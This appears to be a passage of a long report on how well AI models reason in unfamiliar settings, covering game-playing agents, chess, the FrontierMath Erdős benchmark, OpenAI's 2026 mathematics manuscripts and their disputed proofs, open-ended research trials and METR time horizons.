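When Sol played the dangerous games in real time, its success rate fell by 40 points with VISTA and by 11 with AutoPILOT. Without any change to its weights, Sol could therefore work out how to win many games it had seemed unable to play. VISTA's tools for remembering and re-examining images gave no overall benefit in real time over a plain harness, which suggests that seeing the screen clearly wasn't the main difficulty.

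VISTA scored lower partly because the test allows only 100 model calls. It ran out of calls in 208 of its 222 real-time failures. Tripling the limit raised its success rate from 37.5% to 55.0% on a subset of the attempts, still well below the 69.2% AutoPILOT achieved with the original limit.

The program that plays *Praxis Fighter X* works much like a precomputed policy, since it maps what is on the screen to an action without weighing alternatives. But Sol wrote the program during the game, after seeing how earlier attempts failed, so the on-the-fly reasoning took place after those losses and before the program's first move. A person who practises a dodge until it becomes automatic does something similar.

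AutoPILOT won only 11.7% of the dangerous games when it couldn't restart after a loss, but 54.2% with up to 20 restarts. Zhao and colleagues mainly compare harnesses and models with one another, not with people, so these figures don't show whether a person would need fewer attempts. The prompt also described each game and its controls, so AutoPILOT had less to discover than a system playing ARC-AGI-3.

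### Agents trained to play through the screen

Some researchers instead train a model to operate the keyboard and mouse fast enough for real-time play. *Lumine* (2025) reports that training a small open model on 2,400 hours of recorded play from the adventure game *Genshin Impact* produced an agent that follows instructions and completes missions lasting hours. The agent could also play games absent from its training, which the researchers credit to general skills such as moving through 3D spaces. Delays in computing its actions remained a problem even after the researchers spread the work over several graphics processors.

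A team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore announced the game-playing agent Lumine 2 on 2 December 2026. The headline of a Japanese news report, AUTOMATON's *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, says that the agent can finish the role-playing game *Cyberpunk 2077* within 24 hours, but that its performance varies between games and it can be quite clumsy.

Lumine 2 processes the game's images in real time and issues keyboard and mouse commands 30 times a second. It chooses them in batches of six, each covering 200 milliseconds, a much shorter delay than the six seconds of a typical Sol call. It keeps up to 24 seconds of images and up to 15 notes on earlier scenes and its reasoning at the time. If it passes a key and reaches the locked door ten minutes later, it has to rely on a note to recall the key. Without one, it could fail to open the door because of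 its limited memory, even if its reasoning about the door was sound.

The team tested close combat, shooting, driving, navigation and menu use separately, in games such as *Counter-Strike 2* and *Forza Horizon 5*. According to AUTOMATON, continued pre-training of the original model improved all five abilities. Additional training then improved most tasks but made shooting worse. Shooting depends heavily on fast, exact aiming, so the decline probably has more to do with control than understanding. Finishing *Cyberpunk 2077* requires all five abilities, but the game marks the next objective on the player's map, which helps. Players have also published guides to it since 2020.

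Other teams have trained on a wider range of games. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games and identified the players' button presses automatically. Google DeepMind (2026) says its agent SIMA is meant to understand and interact with any game world as a person would, rather than to get a high score. Its successor, SIMA 2, combines a general model with training in virtual worlds, and *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* notes that it can act in worlds it hasn't seen before.

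An agent that succeeds in an unseen game has learned something more general than a memorized route. AlphaStar, which was trained only on StarCraft, could not have done this. But most 3D games share the same basic controls, so an agent that has learned to walk, aim and open menus in a thousand games has little left to learn about walking in the next one, just as practice on millions of generated puzzles could make a new ARC puzzle familiar. A better test of on-the-fly reasoning would give such an agent a game in which a familiar control or object behaves in an unfamiliar way, and count its mistakes before it adjusts.

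### Chess and other board games

Board games avoid most problems of perception and timing. A language model can read a chess position as text and write its move in standard notation. Memorization is a much bigger problem, because chess has centuries of recorded games and commentary. A model can play a respectable opening from memory, so its later moves and its handling of unusual positions are more informative about its reasoning.

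A model that tries to move a rook through its own pawn has lost track of the position or is misapplying the rules, even if the move sounds sensible. How much such illegal moves affect the result depends on the harness, which might list every legal move, allow several retries, or count the first illegal move as a loss. The same model could appear competent when given a list of legal moves but very weak when a single illegal move loses the game.

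Unusual starting positions make memorised openings less useful. Chess960, for example, shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 960 arrangements. The pieces still move as usual, so it tests play from new positions under familiar rules, as the unusual Sokoban levels did.

Changing how the pieces work is a harder test. Wu and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023 by swapping knights and bishops, but the models they used are now several generations old, and the test covered only openings. The prompt also stated the change. A full test of on-the-fly reasoning would hide the new rule, so that a model had to infer it from which moves the game accepted.

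The turn-based browser games in Zhao and colleagues' collection offer more recent evidence about games that wait for the player to act. In *Trichromat*, a box-pushing puzzle, Sol worked out nine moves and sent them all at once. With AutoPILOT, Sol won 83.3% of its attempts at turn-based games, and Claude Opus 5.5 won 70.0%. These results are much better than those of late-2025 models on AI GameStore's slower games, though the two studies used different games, harnesses and measures.

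Tournaments between language models, such as those in Google's Game Arena, can show which model plays best under shared rules, but not whether it plays at a human level, because a model can win every game if its opponents are weak. Ratings earned against other programs also may not carry over to people, as suggested by the gap between the Lichess ratings that Ruoss and colleagues' chess network earned against bots and against humans. A language model's results could be compared directly with people's only if it played rated human opponents under the same time limits and without a list of legal moves.

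## Mathematics, research and other open-ended work

Even the least familiar game has a way to win, software that detects the win, and a set of controls. Much skilled work starts without any of these. A domain is open-ended to the extent that nobody has fixed the goals in advance, success is hard to check, and no list of possible moves exists. The key-and-door game meets none of these conditions, and neither does ARC-AGI-3, because its designers built a definite goal into every game, even though players have to discover it. By contrast, a biologist who notices an odd stretch of DNA has to decide what question it raises and how to investigate it, and nobody can give her the right answer to compare with her own.

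OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they expect the tasks that matter for AGI to be of this kind, more loosely specified and harder to judge. The cases below fit the definition to different degrees.

| Work | Who chose the goal | What decides success | List of moves | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous unsolved problems | Mathematicians | A proof checker | None | Partly |
| METR's timed tasks | METR | Mostly software | None | Partly |
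| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Unclear | A proof checker for some, experts for the rest | None | Partly, some almost fully |
| Unpublished AI research questions | Researchers, in broad terms | The researchers' judgement | None | Almost fully |
| An enzyme discovery | Unclear | Experiments and expert judgement | None | Fully |

### The knowledge-and-feedback claim

*ARC-AGI-3* makes a general claim about where reasoning models succeed:

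1. Reasoning models can automate work in any domain where the underlying language model has enough knowledge and where something gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.
2. This strongly suggests that their ability to reason depends on what they know.
3. Human ability to reason doesn't depend on knowledge of the domain.
4. Reasoning models therefore still rely on training for particular tasks, although they now learn chains of reasoning for those tasks instead of the answers.

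The paper treats the models' limited ability in new domains as a key reason why they fall short of AGI.

The argument's first premise is that knowledge and exact feedback are enough for success, but its conclusion follows only if they are also necessary. Showing that requires evidence that models fail without them. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize had such evidence from its own games, which require no specialist knowledge. Every leading model scored below 1% on them. Astra's results in September removed most of that evidence. A defender of the claim can reply that Astra may have trained on many similar games, and that the games do give exact feedback, because a new level begins when the player wins.

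"Feedback" could also mean two things. A developer can use an automatic checker to reward correct reasoning during training, or a model can use one while it works. *ARC-AGI-3* seems to refer mainly to training, since it discusses the expense of collecting knowledge and building checkers for each domain. A model trained with exact feedback might still reason well on a problem without it.

The paper cites no study for its premise about people. The best support is that volunteers' backgrounds had no clear relation to their results on ARC-AGI-2. But those puzzles deliberately require no expertise, so this is little evidence of how well a chemist would do if asked to reform a tax code. People don't always cope quickly with new rules either, as Tang and colleagues' timed web tasks showed.

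A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. A good lawyer can't immediately prove a theorem in number theory, but she can recognise what she doesn't know, study for several years and keep what she learns. On this version, people and models both need specialist knowledge to reason about specialist problems, but they acquire it differently. A direct test would give reasoning models and experts from other fields the same problem, library and reading time.

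### Why unsolved problems need a controlled test

Unsolved mathematics problems are a good way to test for reasoning that isn't memorisation, provided they really are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician famous for posing hundreds of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website listed the problems as "open", explained that the label meant he didn't know of a solution.

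The claims of 2026 were much stronger. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. According to Quanta Magazine, one AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem before, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The previous best bound was 240.

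These announcements don't reveal how often the models failed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human help. To fill these gaps, the two built a test for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

### FrontierMath Erdős

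Bloom picked the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open on his website in August 2026. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The set contains 68 conjectures covering 65 problems. Each conjecture is written in Lean, the proof-checking language, and a model has to prove or disprove it.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access or human guidance, but it could run Lean, use mathematical software and read an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. An isolated program then checked that the submission proved exactly the right statement and made no extra assumptions.

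Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at Sol's lower rates and allowed it to exceed the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding a third solution, which had actually cost $405.

They also gave Astra extra attempts, with larger budgets and varying software, which don't count towards its score. Across all attempts it resolved five conjectures:

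| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total computing cost at more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

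Astra's score of 3% can't show whether it is better or worse than mathematicians at problems this hard. Bloom chose only problems that nobody had solved, so the human score was zero by construction, and the set leaves out the many equally hard problems that people have solved.

The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. The AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

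Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from OpenAI's October release. Every model Epoch had tested by then had a training cut-off of June or earlier, so none could have learned these solutions in training.

### How new the solutions are

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, gives a sense of what Astra found. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which manage it with a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that there is a limit to this kind of saving. For a set of $n$ numbers whose largest is $N$, he expected that

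$$N \ge c \cdot 2^n$$

for some fixed positive number $c$, however large the set. The best construction before Astra had brought $N$ down to about $0.22 \times 2^n$. Astra proved that no such $c$ exists, because some very large sets fall below any fraction one cares to name. It did so by building a sequence of matrices, or grids of numbers, with special properties and turning them into sets. The proof doesn't indicate how large the sets have to be.

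Astra can't have copied a finished solution to this problem. It can't have repeated the prevailing opinion either, since the answer contradicts Erdős's conjecture. In problem 74, too, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite network existed, and Astra proved that it doesn't. The variety among Astra's repeated attempts also suggests that it wasn't reciting one stored proof. After what they call a superficial first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 contain another three.

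A sceptic can still argue that Astra combined techniques it had learned. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that solutions to open problems often do this, and that a small change to a known method, which everyone had missed, may solve even a famous problem. Human mathematicians also work this way, so the objection doesn't distinguish Astra's reasoning from theirs. Experts will need time to judge how far Astra went beyond the literature.

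The benchmark fits the knowledge-and-feedback claim well, because mathematics has a huge written record and the model could check its Lean code as it worked. *ARC-AGI-3* would therefore predict success here, although the paper also put machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" well out of reach.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant. The ratio of manuscripts to problems isn't a success rate, because several manuscripts can concern one problem and OpenAI left out lesser results.

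Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the model needed little human guidance once it had a question. But OpenAI didn't release the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much they revealed about the solutions. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

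The claims include a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. One mathematician said a person who achieved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, according to *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a New York Times article that The Straits Times republished.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have Lean proofs. The others depend on expert checking, which had barely begun. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that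 the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, but people hadn't read them all, so the true error rate may be higher. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about proofs without a Lean version. Unclear writing also slows the checking. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition and citations in future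 releases.

If Sutherland is right, the release is some evidence against the claim about exact feedback, because the model would have produced many correct proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, where no program can certify each step. But OpenAI may have used Lean or other checkers in training, and perhaps during the work itself, so the manuscripts can't show how a model would perform if it had never had exact feedback.

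### What a verified proof establishes

A Lean check confirms that a formal statement follows from the accepted axioms, but not that the statement is the one people care about or that the accompanying paper gives the same argument. Both problems arose in the autumn of 2026.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The problem is whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code still solves the problem, and OpenAI suggests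 that its models may have found two different proofs.

Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the model could have started from unpublished human ideas. The fact that a problem is unsolved rules out only that the model memorised a complete solution.

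On 26 October, OpenAI announced three further results. One was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output on both.

OpenAI handled the third result differently. It said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, but left a 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists. The committee released Lean code in November, and the physicist and blogger Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official description of the prize problem excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they also establish further properties, and Woit argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence.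 If he is right, the code proves less than OpenAI announced, even if it contains no errors.

### Research without an exact checker

The knowledge-and-feedback claim predicts that models will do worse when no program can check whether the work is good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) is the clearest test so far. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two AI papers that hadn't yet appeared, so the agents couldn't have memorised the findings. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

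The split between engineering and research fits the claim well. A programmer soon learns whether code runs, but no error message appears when an experiment fails to answer its question. Still, two cases can't establish a failure rate, and scientists reject much of one another's work. The authors also knew their questions unusually well, so a fair human comparison would need capable newcomers to attempt them under the same conditions. Both models are older than Astra.

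OpenAI's launch figures for Astra offer looser evidence that models improve more on work that is easy to check. Astra succeeded in exploiting recent software flaws 39.0% of the time, up from 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test where an attack either works or doesn't. Its gains were much smaller on HealthBench Professional, where a language model grades medical answers (60.5% to 63.4%), and on OpenAI's internal design tasks (47.4% to 50.0%). But Astra also gained little on DeepSWE, a test of programming, which is among the easiest kinds of work to check. The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

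In laboratory science, it can be hard even to tell what a model contributed. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If Claude mainly interpreted what the group had told it, it was a useful assistant on a question that people had already identified. If it noticed the system's importance independently, its work was much closer to open-ended discovery. The enzyme system could be real and new in either case, so confirming it in the laboratory wouldn't settle the dispute. Settling it would require dated records of what the group shared and what Claude proposed before and after.

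### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of how much work an AI system can do alone. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model may finish in minutes.

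METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, at about 12 hours. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough, and it described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

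Even an exact time horizon would be weak evidence of adaptation, because it measures a task's length, not its novelty. A twelve-hour job can consist of steps that a model has practised thousands of times, whereas a new kind of problem may take a person only a few minutes. In March 2026, when the best models could finish half of the METR tasks that take people around twelve hours, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games take people a median of about eight minutes. The harness accounted for part of that contrast, but a model can clearly do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

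Long tasks require some adaptation, since a program rarely works the first time and the model has to diagnose what went wrong. But METR's tasks have stated goals and mostly automatic scoring, so they resemble the domains where *ARC-AGI-3* expects reasoning models to do well. A longer horizon on such tasks doesn't show whether a model could manage a twelve-hour task with a vague goal.

### Comparing people and models, and choosing the question

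The First Proof project comes closer to testing people and models on the same new problems. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but never published. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organisers ran four AI systems in the second round and sent the systems' 39 submissions to thirty expert referees. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade.

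This is a strong result for the AI systems, because no solution was available to copy and the referees judged novelty and exposition as well as correctness. However, the humans' perfect score was guaranteed, because the organisers only accepted problems that a contributor had solved. Those contributors also knew the background, because they had come across the problems in their own work. All ten problems were stated exactly, so the systems did not have to formulate them, which may be the hardest part of open-ended work.

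Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark has the same limitation, because it measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that he often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a theorem) than to prove them.

The October manuscripts may contain evidence on this point. Some of the questions they answer were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, and suggest that the model posed them itself. Choosing a question worth answering would come closer to setting a goal than anything the ARC-AGI-3 games require. But a model can also generate thousands of questions and leave people to pick out the interesting ones. The prompts would show who chose the questions, but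 they are unpublished, and Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when asked about this.
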